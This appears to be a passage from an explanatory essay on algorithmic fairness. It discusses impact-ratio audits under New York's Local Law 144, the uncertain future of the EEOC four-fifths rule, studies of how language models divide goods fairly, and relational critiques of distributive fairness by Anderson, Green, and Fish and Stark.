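New York City uses the same calculation in Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers in the city who use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent audit each year and publish the results. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, race and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio. If a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores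 above the median. If 55 percent of men and 45 percent of women do, the ratio for women is 45/55, or 0.82.

The benefit compared in both tests is selection, and every applicant counts as having an equal claim to it. The scoring version of New York's test instead counts a high score as the benefit, whether or not it leads to an interview. Neither test measures what the job pays, whether a disabled applicant could do it in the office provided, or how much each applicant needs it.

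These omissions are easier to defend in a screening test than in a complete account of fairness. A low ratio doesn't by itself mean an American employer has broken the law. Under the established procedure, the employer can reply that the hiring practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicants can then try to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A regulator who uses the ratio this way only needs to assume that a large gap calls for an explanation.

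Selection rates are also more practical than true positive rates, because an auditor can calculate them without knowing who would have done the job well. Even for the people an employer hires, the evidence of performance may be supervisors' ratings, which Obermeyer and colleagues mention as another target that can contain racial and gender bias. A test based on selection rates doesn't need such a target, so bias in the target can't affect the result. The test also meets Rawls's demand for publicity.

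But the same feature means the test doesn't account for differences in need. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the hospital sample and 17.7 percent of those who automatically qualified for extra care, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to qualify as white patients. An auditor who applied the four-fifths calculation would have found a ratio of 0.63 and concluded that the program put white patients at a disadvantage.

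The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an employer accepts 95 percent of men and 80 percent of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.84, which meets the rule. But the employer rejects 5 percent of men and 20 percent of women, so women are four times as likely to be rejected. Because the rule uses a ratio and not a difference, the housing service would meet it with 180 places and fail it with 100.

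### What is in force?

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official backing. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, calling them a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). The office objected that employers could be liable for unequal effects whatever their likely intentions, and that this pressed them to take race into account. It wanted unequal effects to count only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job.

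According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has repeatedly found the law's rules on unequal treatment and unequal effects compatible. The two sides differ over what the law should make equal. The Justice Department wants employers to treat applicants alike, while its critics think the law also protects people from practices that reduce their group's chances without good reason.

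The National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected to take final action to withdraw the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by 20 October the proposal had gone to the White House for review. On that timetable, the guidelines are still in force in December 2026.

Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act's own ban on unjustified unequal effects. The EEOC acknowledges that under the relevant part of the Act it can make binding regulations only about procedure, records and reporting. It has also said that the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Applicants could still sue over a low ratio, but they could expect less help from the EEOC. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission* notes that the agency's enforcement plan shifts its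 focus away from such cases.

A ratio of selection rates is easy to check only if someone keeps the figures. In July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement for larger employers to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argued that the reports are burdensome and unnecessary for enforcing the law. The reports cover current employees, so they can't provide selection rates, though they can suggest where to investigate. Applicant records matter more for the four-fifths rule, and Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a separate proposal to remove the guidelines' record-keeping requirements.

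European Union law sets no numerical threshold like four fifths. Its equality directives prohibit apparently neutral rules that put a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" without a good justification, and judges decide what counts as such a disadvantage. Courts can therefore consider pay, working hours or access to a building as well as selection, but employers can't calculate in advance whether they comply. The AI Act of 2024 classes programs for hiring and assessing people's credit as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't specify a fairness metric. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

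### What do language models equalise?

Someone who asks a language model to divide things fairly may not specify a measure of fairness. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested which ideas of fairness the models' answers follow. One problem has two people and three items, which each person values differently.

| Item | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
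|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 35 |
| Second | 20 | 40 |
| Third | 35 | 25 |

Giving the third item to person 1 and the first to person 2 makes their welfare equal, at 35 each, but person 1 would rather have what person 2 got. Giving the first item to person 1 and the second to person 2 produces 45 and 40. Their welfare is now unequal, but neither prefers the other's share, so the division passes Dworkin's envy test. It also leaves both of them better off than the equal division does. (Each division throws one item away.)

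Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 a set of problems that people had answered in an earlier experiment. In one problem, only one division made everyone's welfare exactly equal. About a third of people proposed it. GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. The models more often proposed divisions that were free of envy or produced a high total.

The results changed when the models had a list of divisions to choose from. GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 hardly ever did. The models' explanations suggest that when they had to devise a division themselves, they tended to hand out items one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely produces equal welfare. Their proposals may therefore have reflected an easy way to solve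 the problem more than any preference about fairness.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, in the position of someone receiving a share. In a typical question, the model is one of four pirates dividing treasure that it values at $236, and its share is worth $73. This is more than a quarter of the total ($59), but the model may prefer another pirate's share. The researchers asked whether the share was acceptable or the model wanted to swap, and compared the answers with those of 150 people who saw the same questions.

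The models were much more likely than people to accept shares that were free of envy, and their approval fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard. They almost never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate but leave them worse off, though people sometimes did. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the much smaller Phi-4. In the three models whose reasoning the researchers examined, the standard depended heavily on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they compared it with an equal portion of the total or checked for envy, but when offered a swap, they looked for the most valuable bundle.

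Han and colleagues left out ideas of fairness based on need or merit. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) includes need. It tested 11 models on medical dilemmas that required a choice between ethical principles. All of them chose justice most often, usually in the form of equal shares of resources and less often as distribution according to need.

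## Is a fair distribution of any benefit enough?

A servant might earn as much as the master, eat the same food and be just as happy, and still have to obey every order. Comparing their incomes, nourishment or happiness would not show what the servant could object to. *Relational equality* is the view that equality is chiefly about people standing as equals, and that shares of a benefit matter mainly because of how they affect this. On this view, Sen's question is important but secondary to the question of how people treat one another.

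Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) defends a version of this view. Her main target is *luck egalitarianism*, the idea that justice should compensate people for undeserved bad luck and leave them with the results of their own choices. She counts Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen as luck egalitarians because they share this aim, though they disagree about what should be equalized. Arneson's reply, *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), describes the ideal similarly, as a society where people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choice or faulty conduct.

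### What is wrong with compensating bad luck?

Some of Anderson's objections concern people whose own choices leave them badly off. An uninsured driver makes an illegal turn, causes a crash and ends up on a respirator. He has no claim of justice to further treatment under the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which Anderson finds in Eric Rakowski's *Equal Justice* (1991). If he survives but loses his sight, this version would let a post office turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone born blind. Parents who give up paid work to look after children have also made a choice, so it offers them nothing if they become poor or depend on a partner who mistreats them.

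Most luck egalitarians avoid such results by making insurance compulsory. Anderson replies that their theory lets them justify this only by telling citizens that they are too foolish to look after themselves.

Anderson also objects to how luck egalitarians help people who are not at fault. To qualify, these people have to show that their bodies, talents or personalities are worse than other people's. Pogge later made the same complaint about capability theorists. Anderson says that such help expresses pity, which depends on thinking that someone is worse off than oneself, rather than compassion, which responds to their suffering. Officials would also have to make intrusive judgements. Before paying for cancer treatment for a soldier who took up smoking in the army, they might have to decide whether the soldier should have resisted it more firmly.

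A luck egalitarian can answer that nobody deserves to die for a bad turn at a junction. Anderson accepts the spirit of this reply, but thinks it leads away from luck egalitarianism. Anyone who gives it wants to guarantee medical care whatever caused the injury, and so no longer decides every claim by whether it arose from choice or luck. She also admits that some of her examples don't apply to every version of luck egalitarianism. The examples are strong objections to the strict version, and they give defenders of milder versions a reason to guarantee particular goods. But they don't show that large unchosen inequalities are acceptable once everyone has those goods.

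### Capabilities for equal citizens

Anderson calls her theory "democratic equality". It aims to end oppression, which includes domination, exploitation and treating people as outcasts, and to create a community whose members stand as equals. There, people accept that they have to justify their actions to one another, and nobody has to grovel to be heard. Sen had noticed that women can demand equal pay without claiming to have lower well-being. Anderson builds her theory around demands of this kind, such as disabled people's campaigns for access to public buildings.

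She agrees with Sen that egalitarians should measure people's freedom by their capabilities, but she thinks society must guarantee only the capabilities people need to escape oppression and take part as equal citizens. These capabilities cover three roles.

| Role | Examples of what a person needs |
|---|---|
| Human being | Food, shelter, medical care, freedom to think and move about |
| Worker in a shared economy | Education, choice of occupation, fair value for one's labour |
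| Citizen | A vote, free speech, access to streets, buses and the post office, being able to appear in public without shame |

Being good at cards is also a capability, but nobody needs it to be an equal citizen, so society doesn't owe anyone lessons. The required level varies by capability. Everyone must have the same number of votes, but people can be equals without being equally well read. Anderson thinks that in the United States they need to be literate in English but don't need a second language.

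Much of the debate about currencies then becomes unnecessary. Louis's taste for claret and Paul's love of photography don't affect their standing as citizens, so nobody has to find out whether they chose those tastes. Sen's disabled person, A, gets a wheelchair, however cheerful A is and whatever caused the disability. Society can still discourage recklessness, because it guarantees only certain goods. A smoker with lung cancer gets treatment but no compensation for lost enjoyment, and a tax on cigarettes can pay for the treatment.

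Anderson thinks that natural bad luck is neither just nor unjust, and that injustice lies in how people respond to it. Deaf people, for example, have a complaint if others have arranged public communication in a way that excludes them. To work out what they are owed, she recommends imagining how society would communicate if nearly everyone were deaf, and trying to provide something close to that. Wheelchair users must be able to enter city hall, but taking an extra minute to get in is not an injustice.

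This theory does not compensate deaf people for the lost pleasure of hearing. Anderson defends this by noting that many deaf people reject the idea that their lives are worse, and resent pity. That is a good reason not to assume they want compensation. Her defense is less convincing for a musician who goes deaf at 60 and misses music every day. The musician may have full access to civil society and still have lost something that a welfarist, or Cohen, would count.

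Anderson also worries less about income inequality than Rawls did. Once everyone has enough to function as an equal, further gaps matter to her mainly when the rich can turn money into political influence or higher status. Luck egalitarians will object that someone born with few marketable talents may still, through no fault of their own, earn a tenth of what a neighbour earns.

### A perfect prediction can still do harm

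In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) applies Anderson's argument to algorithms, along with work by the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. Green calls an analysis of fairness "formal" if it covers only the moment of decision, and "substantive" if it also covers what made the groups different beforehand and what happens to people afterwards.

Suppose a court assesses 100 defendants from each of two groups. If released before trial, 40 in the first group and 20 in the second would reoffend. A program correctly identifies all of them, and the judge detains only them. Neither group has any false positives, and everyone marked as a future offender would have reoffended. The program therefore passes both of the tests that COMPAS could not pass together. But the court jails twice as many people from the first group. If people in that group are more likely to reoffend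 because of past and present discrimination, as Green argues is true of black Americans, the court adds to the harm that discrimination has already caused.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. One reduces the difference between groups before anyone reaches the court, for example through better access to education and housing. The other reduces what people lose by being rated high-risk; for example, a court could offer them practical support instead of detaining them. Green reports that several places have stopped seeking detention for minor offences and non-violent felonies, with no observed rise in reoffending. Algorithms can contribute to such reforms, and some American states already use them to help clear old criminal records.

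These reforms don't refute the proof that the two tests conflict when a program is imperfect, but they make failing either test less harmful. A defendant wrongly rated as high-risk loses much less from an unnecessary offer of help than from months in jail. In Baumann's framework, Green wants to change the values in the utility matrix, while most auditors take those values as given and adjust who gets which decision.

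Green would first ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he thinks formal metrics are appropriate, but he expects that at least one will often be true in serious decisions about people's lives.

### The same bad offer for everyone

Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, use a hiring game to show how equal treatment can coexist with an unequal relationship. A firm offers a candidate a wage, w. If the candidate accepts, the candidate's payoff is w − 1 and the firm's is 2 − w, for a total of 1. A wage below 1 leaves the candidate with less than they need. If the candidate refuses, both get what they could get elsewhere in the market.

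Suppose the going wage elsewhere is 1.5, but the firm and the candidate both believe it is 0.8. The firm offers 0.8 and the candidate accepts, so neither discovers the mistake. Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Everyone does what seems best to them, and nothing that happens contradicts their beliefs, although they may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

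| Offer | What the candidate does | Candidate's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Accepts, believing that other firms pay no more | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | Refuses, knowing that other firms pay 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the firm offers 0.8 to every candidate, it passes all the usual fairness tests. Men and women get the same offers, as do equally qualified people, and nobody's offer would change if their race or sex were different. The firm has no prejudice against any group, and all the candidates are equally productive. But Fish and Stark call the first row "blatantly unfair", because the candidate gains nothing even though a different equilibrium would benefit both sides.

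In the second row, the candidate gets the same offer but is not harmed. An auditor who examined only the firm's program could not tell the two situations apart. To tell them apart, the auditor would also have to know what candidates can do if they refuse, and what they believe they can do.

The result depends on every candidate getting the same bad offer. If the firm offered 0.8 to women and 1.5 to men, an ordinary comparison of wages would reveal the gap. Standard metrics are therefore still useful in this model, but comparing candidates only with one another can miss an unequal relationship between all of them and the firm. Comparing their payoffs with the firm's as well would show −0.2 for the candidates and 1.2 for the firm.

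Fish and Stark acknowledge that their test sets a minimum for payoffs. They also accept that maximizing the lowest payoff would solve the problem in this game, since it leads to a wage of 1.5. Their test is less demanding. A wage of 1.01 would pass it, although the firm would keep 99 percent of the joint gain and the candidate might still believe there was nowhere else to go. They mean the test to catch only the worst cases, and they leave more realistic situations, where people disagree about what the payoffs are, for later work.

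### What staff at a microlender worried about

Kiva, an American nonprofit, lets members of the public lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion in 79 countries. Its software recommends loans to lenders and so influences which borrowers get money. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025 to find out what they thought fairness required.

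A standard audit might compare how often loans get funded in different countries, or for men and women. The employees discussed such outcomes, but they also had many other concerns. They wanted to present borrowers with dignity, and one worried that a large, clear photograph of a smiling face would steer lenders towards that person. Another was uneasy about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans did the most good. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets do with stalls. Employees also disagreed with a simple case for personal recommendations, because showing lenders loans like those they had made before might keep them lending, which would help more borrowers, but might also narrow their choices.

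Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues sort these concerns into how Kiva treats people, how it makes decisions and who gets what. They suggest indicators for all three, including the emotion a photograph conveys, the percentage of lenders who search for loans themselves, and what users say about the fairness of the site. But when each workshop group had to pick three key indicators, the most popular were whether lenders kept using Kiva and how often loans got funded when they were about to expire or nearly complete, neither of which measures dignity.

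Suppose Kiva found that borrowers in one country smiled less in their photographs and got less money, and so advised them all to smile. Funding rates might become equal, but poor people would have to look cheerful to please lenders. Anderson would object to this even if every borrower got a loan.

The workshops are weak evidence about what borrowers want, because no borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers say they had no access to lenders' details, and that involving borrowers would have raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. This omission is a particular problem for a relational view of fairness, because the people with the least power over the site had no say in how to judge it.

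### Can standing be a currency?

People who think of justice as distribution can reply that standing, respect and power are benefits too. Rawls put the social bases of self-respect on his list of primary goods, and Sen counted appearing in public without shame as a capability. Anderson includes being respected among the functionings, and giving everyone the same number of votes distributes one kind of power equally. Defenders of distribution can therefore say that the servant has too little authority and the Kiva borrower too little control over how others see them. They can add that an audit has to count something, such as how many people could appeal against a decision, or how many had to reveal private facts to get help. Anderson can't easily object to this, since she wants objective tests of disadvantage.

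Much of this dispute is verbal. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to let rejected applicants see and challenge its reasons. One adviser wants the bank to distribute control over decisions more equally, and another wants it to treat applicants as equals. Both recommend the same change. It also makes little difference whether we call Anderson a capability theorist who cares about relationships or a relational theorist who uses capabilities.

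It matters whether other benefits can make up for low standing. Someone who enters every benefit in one utility matrix might value a loan at +10 and a humiliating interview at −2. The bank could then offset the humiliation by lending a little more. Anderson thinks a remedy should match the injustice, so excluded people should be included, not paid for staying outside. A designer who agrees will set a separate requirement for how the bank treats applicants, one that no amount of money can satisfy.

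The two approaches can also require different data. A program that allocates medical care on luck-egalitarian principles might need data on whether patients smoked or drove carelessly. One based on Anderson's principles would use these facts only where they help to predict which treatment will work.

Luck egalitarians and Anderson may also disagree about which groups to compare. Luck egalitarians have reason to worry about any unchosen disadvantage, including that of children whose birth month always makes them the youngest in their school year. For Anderson, a gap between races or sexes is more serious than one between birth months, because people have long used race and sex to rank one another. Her view gives auditors a reason to start with such groups, but it could also lead them to overlook people who are unlucky but not oppressed.

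The largest practical difference is in what a designer may change. If the only task is to distribute detention fairly, a more accurate risk score looks like progress, and the perfect program in the example would complete the task. Green would still ask why the court jails people for being high-risk, and might use the same predictions to decide whom to offer housing or a ride to the hearing.
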